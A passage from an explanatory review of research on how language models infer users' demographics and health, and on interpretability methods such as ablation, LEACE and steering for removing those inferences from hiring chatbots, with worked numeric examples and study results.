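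On two of the tasks, the difference between Black and White users' results also reversed depending on whether the cue was a conversation or the user's stated race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) likewise reports that differences between groups can reverse when the cue changes.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may treat an explicit statement as a request to personalize the answer, which is a sensible reading of someone who writes "I am autistic" before asking for advice. Yildirim's and Wohn's experiments use explicit statements, the type of cue that produced the most differences for age, gender and race. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much an illness would matter if the model had only inferred it, and they might even get the direction of the effect wrong. The job applicant's tiredness, career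 gap and flexible mornings are more like the cues in a real conversation.

### Topic in place of identity

Real conversations pose a different problem because people in different groups talk about different things. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, benefits, law, politics and medicine to the end of real conversations, and found that conversation topic predicted the advice better than demographics did. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360. Recommendations differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

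The team then compared pairs of users in one of the two collections of conversations. The table shows the average difference in the salary that Gemma 3 12B recommended to the two users in a pair:

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A different conversation topic added about $170 to $190 to the difference in recommended salaries, and a different group added $3 to $14. Across the models, conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and those about budgets or job searches to lower ones. Some of the links make little sense. For example, users who had been discussing pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

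Conversation topics can still put one group at a disadvantage. Younger people talk about job searches more often, and they received slightly lower salary recommendations on average. This can happen without the model estimating anyone's age, which may be why telling the models to disregard the user's characteristics reduced the differences only for political questions.

Suppose a hiring chatbot writes less favorable summaries of applicants with career gaps, whatever the reason for the gap. People with chronic illnesses presumably have more gaps, so on average they would get less favorable summaries even if the chatbot never represented anyone as ill. In that case, trying to remove its estimate of illness would not change the summaries. An auditor who found less favorable summaries for ill applicants would have to rule out the effect of career gaps before attributing the difference to the user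 model.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem for race, gender and age. For each of 50 scenarios, GPT-4o wrote several versions of a five-turn conversation about the same topic. In one version, every user message contains a cue to the user's identity, such as a food or a hobby. Another version replaces the cues with neutral details, and another states the attribute.

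Researchers could write interviews in which every applicant has the same two-year employment gap and asks for flexible mornings. One applicant would mention regular clinic appointments and another a child's school run, and neither would name a condition. If the model's summaries differed, the gap and the request could not explain the difference. The mention of a clinic might still explain it, rather than the applicant's own health, so a third applicant should mention taking a parent to the same appointments.

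### Useful adaptation and unfair treatment

Users sometimes need a different answer because of a health condition. A person who takes a blood thinner and asks about painkillers should get a warning about ibuprofen, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would serve this user worse. So different answers to ill and healthy users do not by themselves show that a model is unfair.

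For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 adults with disabilities about what they tell chatbots and how chatbots use it. Several complained that a chatbot had failed to use information it already had. One user had told a chatbot about their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet. When they later said they felt unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk.

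Some users complained that the assistant kept bringing up their care or benefits when they didn't want it to. One user once mentioned that caregivers help in the morning, and the assistant now ends its reminders to drink water with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Another user, who receives disability benefits, kept getting warnings about losing them.

Two participants judged such uses by whether the disability was relevant to the current question. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain which earlier remark it was using and why. An explanation lets the user correct a mistake. The ibuprofen warning can meet both standards by naming the blood thinner.

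Autism is relevant to the autistic user's question about an evening with coworkers, but that alone doesn't determine how the model should answer. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found the cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilizing. One objected that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Even if many autistic people would prefer to stay home, this user may have asked because they want to go. The model could instead explain how to make the evening less tiring and leave the choice to them.

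Some wrong estimates also do more harm than others. A healthy person who gets an unnecessary warning about a painkiller loses a few seconds, and if the estimate is uncertain, the assistant can ask what other medicines the person takes. If a hiring chatbot wrongly classifies an applicant as ill, the applicant may lose the job without seeing the summary. The chatbot can't resolve the uncertainty by asking, because the ADA restricts questions about health before a job offer. Unlike the person buying a painkiller, the applicant gains nothing from the estimate, since the employer can arrange flexible mornings without it.

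Suppression that suits a hiring chatbot could therefore be harmful in a general assistant. If a company removed all information about disability from an assistant's activations, the assistant might stop mentioning disability benefits to users who don't want to hear about them, but it might also recommend walking to more users who can't walk.

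## Removing an attribute from the activations

A hiring company that doesn't want illness to influence its chatbot can say so in the prompt, or it can change the chatbot's activations while the chatbot runs. Changing activations requires access to the network's internals, which anyone has for open models such as Llama but outside companies usually don't have for GPT or Claude. Most methods start from a direction in the activations that represents the attribute, and they differ in what they do with it. Searches up to December 2026 found no published test of these methods on users' health, so the evidence here is extrapolated from tests on race, gender and age.

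### Ablation

Ablation removes the component of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Let h be the activation and v the direction, scaled to length 1. The component is the multiply-and-add score vᵀh, and α sets how much of it to remove:

h′ = h − α (vᵀh) v = (I − α v vᵀ) h

The second form says the same thing with a single matrix, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.

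Suppose a network has only three numbers per position, its direction for chronic illness is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the tired applicant's activation is h = (2, 1, 3). The component of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. With α = 1, we subtract 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h and get (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose component along v is zero. The third number stays the same because v's third entry is 0.

With α = 5, we subtract 10v and get (−4, −7, 3). The component is now −8, so the edit has reversed the attribute instead of deleting it. Ablation multiplies the component by 1 − α, and any α above 1 changes its sign. The table adds a second applicant, whom the network represents as healthy with a component of −1:

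| α | Component, "ill" applicant | Component, "healthy" applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 5 | −8 | 4 |

Only α = 1 makes the two applicants look alike. At α = 5, their positions are reversed and four times as far apart as before, so a chatbot that penalized illness would now penalize the healthy applicant.

Even α = 1 can change more than the intended attribute, because directions for different concepts are rarely perpendicular. *MANCE* (2026) gives two reasons for the overlap: attributes such as profession and gender are correlated in the training data, and networks pack many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. Researchers usually don't know which other concepts an edit will disturb, so they can't just add a rule to protect those concepts.

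### Affine editing

Setting a component to zero makes sense only if zero is a neutral value. Suppose that the component averages 2 for applicants the network represents as ill and −1 for those it represents as healthy. The midpoint is 0.5. Affine editing moves the component to a target value b, such as this midpoint:

h′ = h − (vᵀh − b) v

For the tired applicant and b = 0.5, we subtract 1.5v = (0.9, 1.2, 0) and get (1.1, −0.2, 3), whose component along v is 0.5. As with ablation at α = 1, everyone's activations end up with the same component along v.

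The choice between 0 and 0.5 hardly matters here, but it would if the two averages were 41 and 40. Zero would then be far from anything the network normally computes, and later layers might fail to process it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a similar problem. After the race and gender components were set to zero, some models still worked, but Google's Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers, a failure that affine editing avoided.

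The midpoint is a less obvious choice for health than for gender. If 2 percent of applicants are ill, nearly everyone starts near the healthy average, and moving them to the midpoint shifts them about halfway toward the ill average. A better target might be the average component in conversations that reveal nothing about health.

### Iterative nullspace projection

After researchers remove one direction, a new linear classifier can often still predict the attribute from other directions that correlate with it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this on the edited vectors until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value. Each removal projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace,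 the set of vectors it scores as zero. For a yes-or-no attribute, each round removes one dimension.

The resulting vectors are linearly guarded, meaning no linear classifier can predict the attribute from them better than by guessing without them. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors for the thousands of words most strongly associated with men or with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent.

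The learned directions removed much more information than hand-picked ones. Removing ten learned directions lowered linear accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten directions based on word pairs such as "he" and "she" lowered it only to 80.7 percent. A health direction based on a few obvious contrasts, such as "ill" and "healthy", might leave just as much information behind.

Many rounds of removal can also damage other information. The team used 300 classifiers to remove gender from the representations that BERT, an older language model, produced for a collection of short biographies. A program that predicted people's professions from these representations became fairer, but its accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

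Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022) found that a single well-chosen projection can hide an attribute about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the other information less. The projection removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors.

### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that activations are linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average activation, which is why one projection can be enough.

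Half of the proof shows that a linear classifier can't detect the attribute if every group has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activation. Commonly used loss functions are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the average output. The classifier can therefore do no better than it would if we replaced each activation with its group's average. If those averages are equal, the replaced activations are all identical and give the classifier no information about which group each one came from.

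Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two groups whose averages differ by δ, and activations with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

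r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

LEACE thus moves each activation along the line between the two averages, like the single projection, but by a different amount. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated numbers per position, with variances of 4 and 1, and δ = (1, 1). If x is measured from the average, the single projection subtracts δ times (0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂). LEACE subtracts δ times (0.2·x₁ + 0.8·x₂), because the first number varies more and is a less reliable sign of the attribute. This reduces the average squared change to the activations from 2.5 to 1.6.

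In practice, LEACE's advantage over INLP is larger. To erase parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. On the biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of profession prediction from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. A measure of how unequally the program recognized men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose again to 0.158 when the team retrained the program on the edited representations. A company that erased an attribute and then trained its chatbot further would have to measure the effect of the erasure again.

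A later layer of a chatbot can recover an attribute that an earlier edit removed. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to every layer in order, fitting each edit to activations that already reflect the earlier edits. When they removed parts of speech from LLaMA 7B in this way, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions had no effect. Parts of speech help a language model predict almost every word, while health is relevant much less often, so erasing health would probably raise the error less.

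### What the guarantee covers

LEACE protects only against linear classifiers. Nonlinear ones can still recover the attribute, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) stress in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. A chatbot's layers are also nonlinear, so the chatbot could still use what remains of the attribute.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit, and only for those data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for a health attribute, though in X-ray images rather than a user model. The researchers used LEACE to remove signs of a chest tube from numerical representations of chest X-rays, which other programs would use to diagnose a collapsed lung. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After the edit, linear classifiers were worse at diagnosing a collapsed lung, but classifiers could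 still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE makes the attribute groups' average activations equal within each diagnosis and recovers most of the lost performance.

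Illness and career gaps are presumably associated too. Erasing information about illness from the activations across all applicants could also remove some of what the chatbot represents about career gaps, and still leave illness detectable among applicants with career gaps.

Fitting LEACE also requires a label for every activation. In a conversation of several hundred tokens, it is unclear which tokens to label "ill". Karvonen and Marks give this as a reason the method is hard to apply to current chatbots. Work on demographic biases in these chatbots has relied more on ablation and affine editing.

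### From cues to movie recommendations

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le compared models' answers in conversations containing cues to race, gender or age with their answers in neutral versions of the same conversations. Each conversation ended with a request for five movies. They used 50 pairs of conversations for each of nine groups and tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

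They measured the change in recommendations in two ways. The first is the distance in meaning between the plots of the two sets of movies. The second is the share of movies that GPT-4o associates with the group, minus the same share for the neutral version.

Inside the network, they subtracted the neutral activation from the cued one at the last token of the request:

ΔA = A(cued) − A(neutral)

To choose the layers, they copied the activation from the cued run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. They kept the ten layers where this brought the neutral run's next-token prediction closest to the cued run's.

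The recommendations tended to change more when ΔA was larger relative to the activation for the request alone. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues to Asian identity in Llama-3-8B. Cues to Black identity changed the recommendations of all five models, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 for plot distance. Cues to White identity did not significantly change any model's recommendations, with correlations of at most 0.34.

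A network computes its output from its activations, so some correlation between the two is unsurprising. The correlation suggests that the team looked in the right layers, but it doesn't show that the network had estimated anyone's race. If someone mentions a Kwanzaa celebration, the network may recommend movies about Black culture because of the topic, not because it inferred the person's race. Yan and colleagues say that their design can't separate these two explanations.

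In another experiment, the conversations contained cues to two attributes at once. ΔA was roughly a weighted sum of its values for each attribute alone. In Llama, the average weights were 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender. The recommendations changed less than this might suggest. In the three smaller models, the shift was 28 to 38 percent below the sum of the shifts for each attribute alone.

Testing suppression on one cue can understate its effect when another cue is present. Suppose one cue shifts the output by 0.3, another by 0.2, and both together by 0.33 instead of 0.5. Removing the first cue completely leaves a shift of 0.2, so the shift falls by only 0.13, less than half of what that cue causes alone. Similarly, if an applicant seemed both old and ill, removing only the illness might appear to achieve little.

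### Ablation compared with an instruction

The team averaged ΔA over the conversations to get one direction per attribute, and from each direction removed the component along the other attribute in the conversation. They ablated the resulting directions in a few influential layers of the three smaller models, with α between 0.5 and 5. For comparison, they instructed the models to ignore demographics.

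Ablation usually worked better than the instruction, as measured by plot distance. On Qwen3-8B at α = 5, its effect was up to 9.2 times as large, mainly because the instruction did almost nothing in that case. Ablation moved the recommendations by 0.055 and the instruction moved them by 0.006. On Mistral-7B, the instruction moved the recommendations slightly toward the stereotype for three of the six targets.

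But plot distance grows whenever an edit changes the movies, regardless of what the edit removed, so the share of movies associated with the targeted group is more informative. That share fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings, and in 3 of those the share for the other attribute stayed about the same. The table lists the seven settings, with changes in percentage points. The team chose the α with the largest reduction for each setting, and the α = 1 column is for comparison.

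| Model and attributes in the conversation | Attribute removed | Best α | Change at best α | Change for the other attribute | Change at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, race and gender | Gender | 5 | −16.9 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | Gender | 5 | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, race and gender | Race | 2 | −3.0 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | Age | 5 | −2.4 | +2.7 | −1.1 (significant) |
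| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | 4 | −13.0 | −10.4 | −5.9 (significant) |
| Qwen3-8B, race and gender | Race | 5 | −9.2 | no data | −1.9 (significant) |
| Qwen3-8B, gender and age | Gender | 5 | −3.0 | −12.8 | +1.8 |

All seven headline results for suppression come from α = 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large, as in the three-number example. With α = 1, which only deletes the component, the most selective result (gender in Mistral) shrinks from 16.9 points to 0.9, and the targeted share falls significantly in only 3 of the 18 settings. Most of the apparent suppression therefore comes from pushing the model away from the group, which would be of little use to a hiring company that wanted equal treatment.

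The stronger edit also changed the answers more broadly. The recommendations overlapped with the unedited ones by 76 to 89 percent at α = 1, but by only 39 to 59 percent at α = 5. The team checked general ability with 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5.

Ablation also did not always lower the share of associated movies more than the instruction did. On Llama-3-8B, the instruction lowered the share for gender or age by 5 to 8 points in four settings where ablation didn't lower it at all. A company should therefore test both on its own model, and the instruction takes almost no effort to try.

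### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks tested instructions and affine editing on hiring decisions. Models read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate. Versions of the same résumé had different names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

The instructions seemed to work when there was little other context. In four open models, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, including the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

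The gap disappeared when those three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

The reason the instructions failed is not entirely clear. Karvonen and Marks suspected the passages about diversity in Meta's description, but the bias remained about as large after they deleted them. Part of the reason may be that the instructions were always weak, and the simple test left too little room for bias to reveal this. The open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of all candidates in that test, and if a model accepts 95 percent, the rates for two groups of equal size can differ by at most 10 points. With the realistic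 details, Mistral accepted only 40 percent, so a larger gap was possible.

For the affine edit, the researchers used a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios. They averaged the activations over all tokens for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation. They then moved the components for race and gender to the midpoint between the groups, at every token and in every layer. This reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all.

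The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni network. Some résumés mentioned the historically Black colleges Howard or Morehouse, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory. This is encouraging for removing health attributes, because applicants are more likely to hint at an illness than to state it. But a college can be a stronger cue than a request for flexible mornings, and the probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on explicit statements did poorly on natural conversations.

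The cost varied by model. The table shows the change in MMLU accuracy and the average interview rate in the realistic setting:

| Model | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

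Correcting bias can't fully explain the changes in interview rates, though Karvonen and Marks consider it the main cause. If White candidates' rate rose by 12 points to match Black candidates', the average would rise by 6. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add at most another 6. Gemma-3 12B's average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. An employer might not notice this if its fairness test only compares groups.

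Affine editing is useful because the group a model favors changes, and the method doesn't require knowing in advance which group that is. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favored White candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant difference in 2026.

Searches found no published replication of the affine edit in hiring. Nguyen and Tan, whose earlier work Karvonen and Marks discuss, had used a different method to remove race from two smaller models. Their method roughly halved the bias but did not generalize well to differently worded prompts.

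### From a measured disability effect to a health direction

Karvonen and Marks did not test disability or pregnancy. The closest work on disability, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), measures a difference in activations but doesn't remove it. In that study, models chose between two candidates whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. Across 20 models trained to follow instructions, candidates with a disability were about 6 percent less likely to get the job than otherwise identical candidates.

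For three of the models, Wang, Shen and Thaler changed one candidate's status to "disabled", kept everything else the same, and subtracted the original activations from the new ones. They then measured how far the difference pushed the model toward choosing that candidate. In Olmo-3-32B, instruction training shifted this push against candidates with a disability in the final layer, but in favor of women and Black candidates.

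Averaging the same subtraction over many pairs could give a direction to ablate, but that direction would represent a disability stated in someone's résumé. The model's user in this experiment is the recruiter, so ablating the direction might not change what a chatbot infers about an applicant it is talking to.

Finding a direction for the hiring chatbot would require matched interviews that differ only in whether the applicant has the condition. The depression vector in Gemma doesn't meet this standard, because the texts used to derive it also differ in topic and mood. As in a comparison of summaries, both applicants in a pair need the same career gap and the same request for flexible mornings. Averaging ΔA over many pairs cancels whatever varies from one interview to the next, such as the job or the applicant's hobbies, but the direction still includes anything that always accompanies the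 condition.

The ill applicant is therefore best paired with one who takes a parent to the same clinic, because the medical vocabulary then cancels out. The direction will still contain a difference between patients and caregivers that is unrelated to illness, so researchers should vary the relative and the reason for the visit.

They would also have to build a separate direction for each of several conditions, such as diabetes, depression and multiple sclerosis. If these directions are nearly parallel, ablating one might suppress the chatbot's estimates of all three conditions. Otherwise, an edit that works for diabetes could leave the estimate of depression unchanged, and the company would need to make a separate edit for each condition or remove several directions together.

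The test interviews should use cues that don't occur in the interviews used to find the direction. An edit at α = 1 should be compared with both a plain instruction and an edit along a random direction of the same size. If the edit works, the matched applicants will get equally favorable summaries. The summaries should still mention the flexible mornings, and the chatbot should recommend about the same share of applicants as before.

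## Steering an attribute toward another value

Removing the tired applicant's supposed illness should leave the chatbot's network with no estimate of their health. Steering gives it a different estimate, such as "healthy" or "no condition indicated", by adding a multiple of a vector to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

In the three-number example, the direction for chronic illness was v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the tired applicant's activation (2, 1, 3) had a component of 2 along it. Applicants whom the network represented as healthy had an average component of −1. Setting α = −3 changes the tired applicant's activation to (0.2, −1.4, 3), whose component along v is also −1. The network now represents the applicant as healthy, although they never said they were.

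The same edit moves an applicant who started at −1 to −4. The two applicants are still 3 apart, so a linear probe can distinguish them as easily as before. To give both the same value, α has to depend on the activation. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule α = wᵀh + c. With w = −v and c = b, this is the affine edit that moves everyone to b, but the paper's method learns w and c from examples of the desired output.

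These experiments steered the language and style of a chatbot's replies, not its estimates about users. Across two Llama models, average accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning was 70.7 percent without steering, 62.3 percent with a constant steering strength α, and 68.1 percent with a learned one. Steering two attributes at once with constant strengths lowered accuracy to 41.6 percent, and training the two rules together raised it to 63.9 percent. A company that wanted to steer several health conditions at once would have to check for a similar loss. As with ablation, the experiments concern other attributes, so applying their results to users' health is an extrapolation.

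### Directions for reading and directions for steering

The simplest choice for v is a difference-of-means vector, the average activation for texts with the attribute minus the average for texts without it. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), earlier analyses suggest that the success of steering often depends more on the choice of texts than on the choice of model.

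A linear probe's weight vector also gives a direction, but a direction that works well for detecting an attribute can work poorly for changing it. In the two-number example for LEACE, the group averages differed by (1, 1), but the first number varied more, so the best linear probe has weights proportional to (0.25, 1). An edit along this direction changes the second number four times as much as the first, even though the group averages differ equally in both.

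Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared a range of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. In the two-number example, λ = 0 gives the probe's direction (0.25, 1), and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ. The researchers compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount, so that no direction could do better just by disrupting the model more.

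For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probing directions had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ reached only 0.60 to 0.89. But when used to steer truthfulness, a direction near the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and directions between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. This gain disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. Still, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering direction lay closer to Δμ than the best probing direction did.

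Chen and colleagues' control probes fit this pattern. They read users' attributes less accurately than the reading probes but changed the replies more. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) recounts a similar finding by Frising and Balcells for personality traits, where the directions were effective probes but weaker steering vectors. So if steering along an accurate illness probe left a chatbot's summaries unchanged, the summaries might still depend on the supposed illness, because the edit might have used the wrong direction.

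A company might also try to find the direction in an open model and transfer it to its own. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer directions. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred difference-of-means vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own vector, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. The 12 cases involve only three models, and nine were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria. Still, a company that transferred an illness direction would have to test whether steering with it changes the summaries, even if it detects illness accurately.

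### Steering toward what the user said

Steering has a clear target when users have stated the attribute. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested simulated users who introduced themselves, for example as a man, and then discussed things stereotypically associated with another group, such as designing clothes. After six rounds, the probe on Llama assigned users the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. In Gemma, stereotypes often outweighed the introduction. When users said they were Black but discussed stereotypically Asian interests, the probe predicted "Asian" 65.9 percent of the time and "Black" 34.1 percent.

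To correct this, the researchers added the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations in ten layers. They then asked questions whose answers could depend on the user's identity, such as a request for a story about the user's favorite hobby. The table shows how often Gemma's answers mentioned the stated group and no other:

| Stated identity | Stereotypes about | No stereotypes | Stereotypes | Stereotypes and steering |
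|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Women | 56.5% | 46.4% | 81.4% |
| Non-binary | Women | 56.9% | 31.4% | 76.1% |
| Black | Asian people | 57.4% | 49.8% | 88.1% |
| White | Asian people | 37.1% | 33.7% | 41.8% |

Steering reversed the effect of the stereotypes but overcorrected, so that in every row Gemma mentioned the user's identity more often than it did in conversations without stereotypes. An edit that makes a network represent an applicant as healthy could lead the chatbot to comment on the applicant's good health when nobody asked. Increasing the steering strength eventually made the text incoherent. At the strength the researchers chose for Gemma, it wrote an ordinary story about a man named Michael in his garden. At two and a half times that strength, the man sat in his "working son", and with still stronger steering the story broke down into repetition.

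The job applicant hasn't stated whether they are ill, so their case is more like that of users who reveal nothing and then mention stereotypical interests. For these users, the researchers steered toward the probe's "no information" category. They tested 12 groups in each of three models. The table shows how often answers mentioned the stereotyped group and no other in five of these cases:

| Model and stereotyped group | No stereotypes | Stereotypes | Stereotypes and steering toward "no information" |
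|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, women | 20.4% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Gemma, men | 19.8% | 34.6% | 27.5% |
| Llama, Asian people | 2.1% | 25.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama, Hispanic people | 0% | 34.3% | 42.0% |
| OLMo, Black people | 31.3% | 32.5% | 43.8% |

Steering undid between a quarter and a half of the stereotypes' effect for gender in Gemma, but it made the answers more stereotyped in the other three cases. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that steering generally did not have the desired effect on answers.

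One possible reason is that the probe learned "no information" from greetings such as "Hello, how are you doing?", which it had to distinguish from introductions such as "Hello, I am a teenager". Its direction may therefore represent the lack of an introduction rather than uncertainty about the user. Adding a vector also leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged, so the network could represent a user as both "not introduced" and "Hispanic". If the same happened with health, the network would still represent the user as ill after being steered toward "no condition indicated".

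### Patching a patient's gender

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another and doesn't require a direction. If the output of the second run changes, the copied activation contained something that affects the output. Yan, Wu and Le used this method to choose their layers.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used this method on the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct. The people in question are patients described in a text, so the results are not about user models. When asked to describe a typical patient with multiple sclerosis, OLMo made the patient a woman 94 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent of real patients in the US. The team saved the output of one layer's MLP at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the name of the disease in the request.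 To find the right layer and token, they calculated how much of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" each patch achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

For example, a rise from 0.06 to 0.53 gives a score of 0.5. The best place to insert the activation was layer 18, in the middle of the network, at the last token of the disease's name. Inserting it there at its original strength did not change the patients' gender, but doubling the strength made every patient male. The descriptions remained fluent.

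Race was more spread out across layers than gender. Patches in an early layer and in several middle layers affected it, but patching any single layer worked less well than it did for gender. Patching 11 neighboring layers at once had a larger effect.

The activation from a disease's name could also encode gender. An activation from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer made the model describe patients with multiple sclerosis as male. It also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. A vector for illness could therefore encode gender if most of the ill people in the texts used to compute it had conditions associated with the same gender.

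Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether gender and race affect OLMo's judgments of depression risk. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed words that revealed gender, and set the patient's gender by patching. OLMo judged the patient to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the gender was set to female than when it was set to male. In a similar test of race, it did so 8.25 points more often for Black than for white patients, though this difference varied widely with the wording of the question. Stating race in the prompt instead produced a difference of 4.3 points, so doubling the patched activation may have exaggerated the effect of race.

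If the hiring chatbot estimates health in a similar way, an applicant's gender or race could raise its estimate of depression even without cues to illness. The interviews used to test a health edit should therefore vary gender and race as well as cues to illness.

### Features for race in clinical notes

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns by reconstructing the activation from these features. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts in which it is most active. They can then raise the feature's value to steer the model, or ablate the feature by setting its value to zero, and convert the features back into an activation.

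Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied this method to hospital discharge notes and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The race studied is again the patient's. The features' existing labels were based on general text and were often wrong for medicine. For example, a feature labeled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements. Labels for health features found in general text would also need checking before anyone used them on job interviews.

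In each model, the feature that best predicted a patient's race responded to "African American", cocaine use and incarceration. When the researchers raised this feature while the models judged whether a patient might become belligerent, the share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Raising features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' explanations never gave race as a reason.

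Ablating the feature reduced bias in a simple task, in which the models made up a patient with a given condition. The table shows how often the patient was Black:

| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

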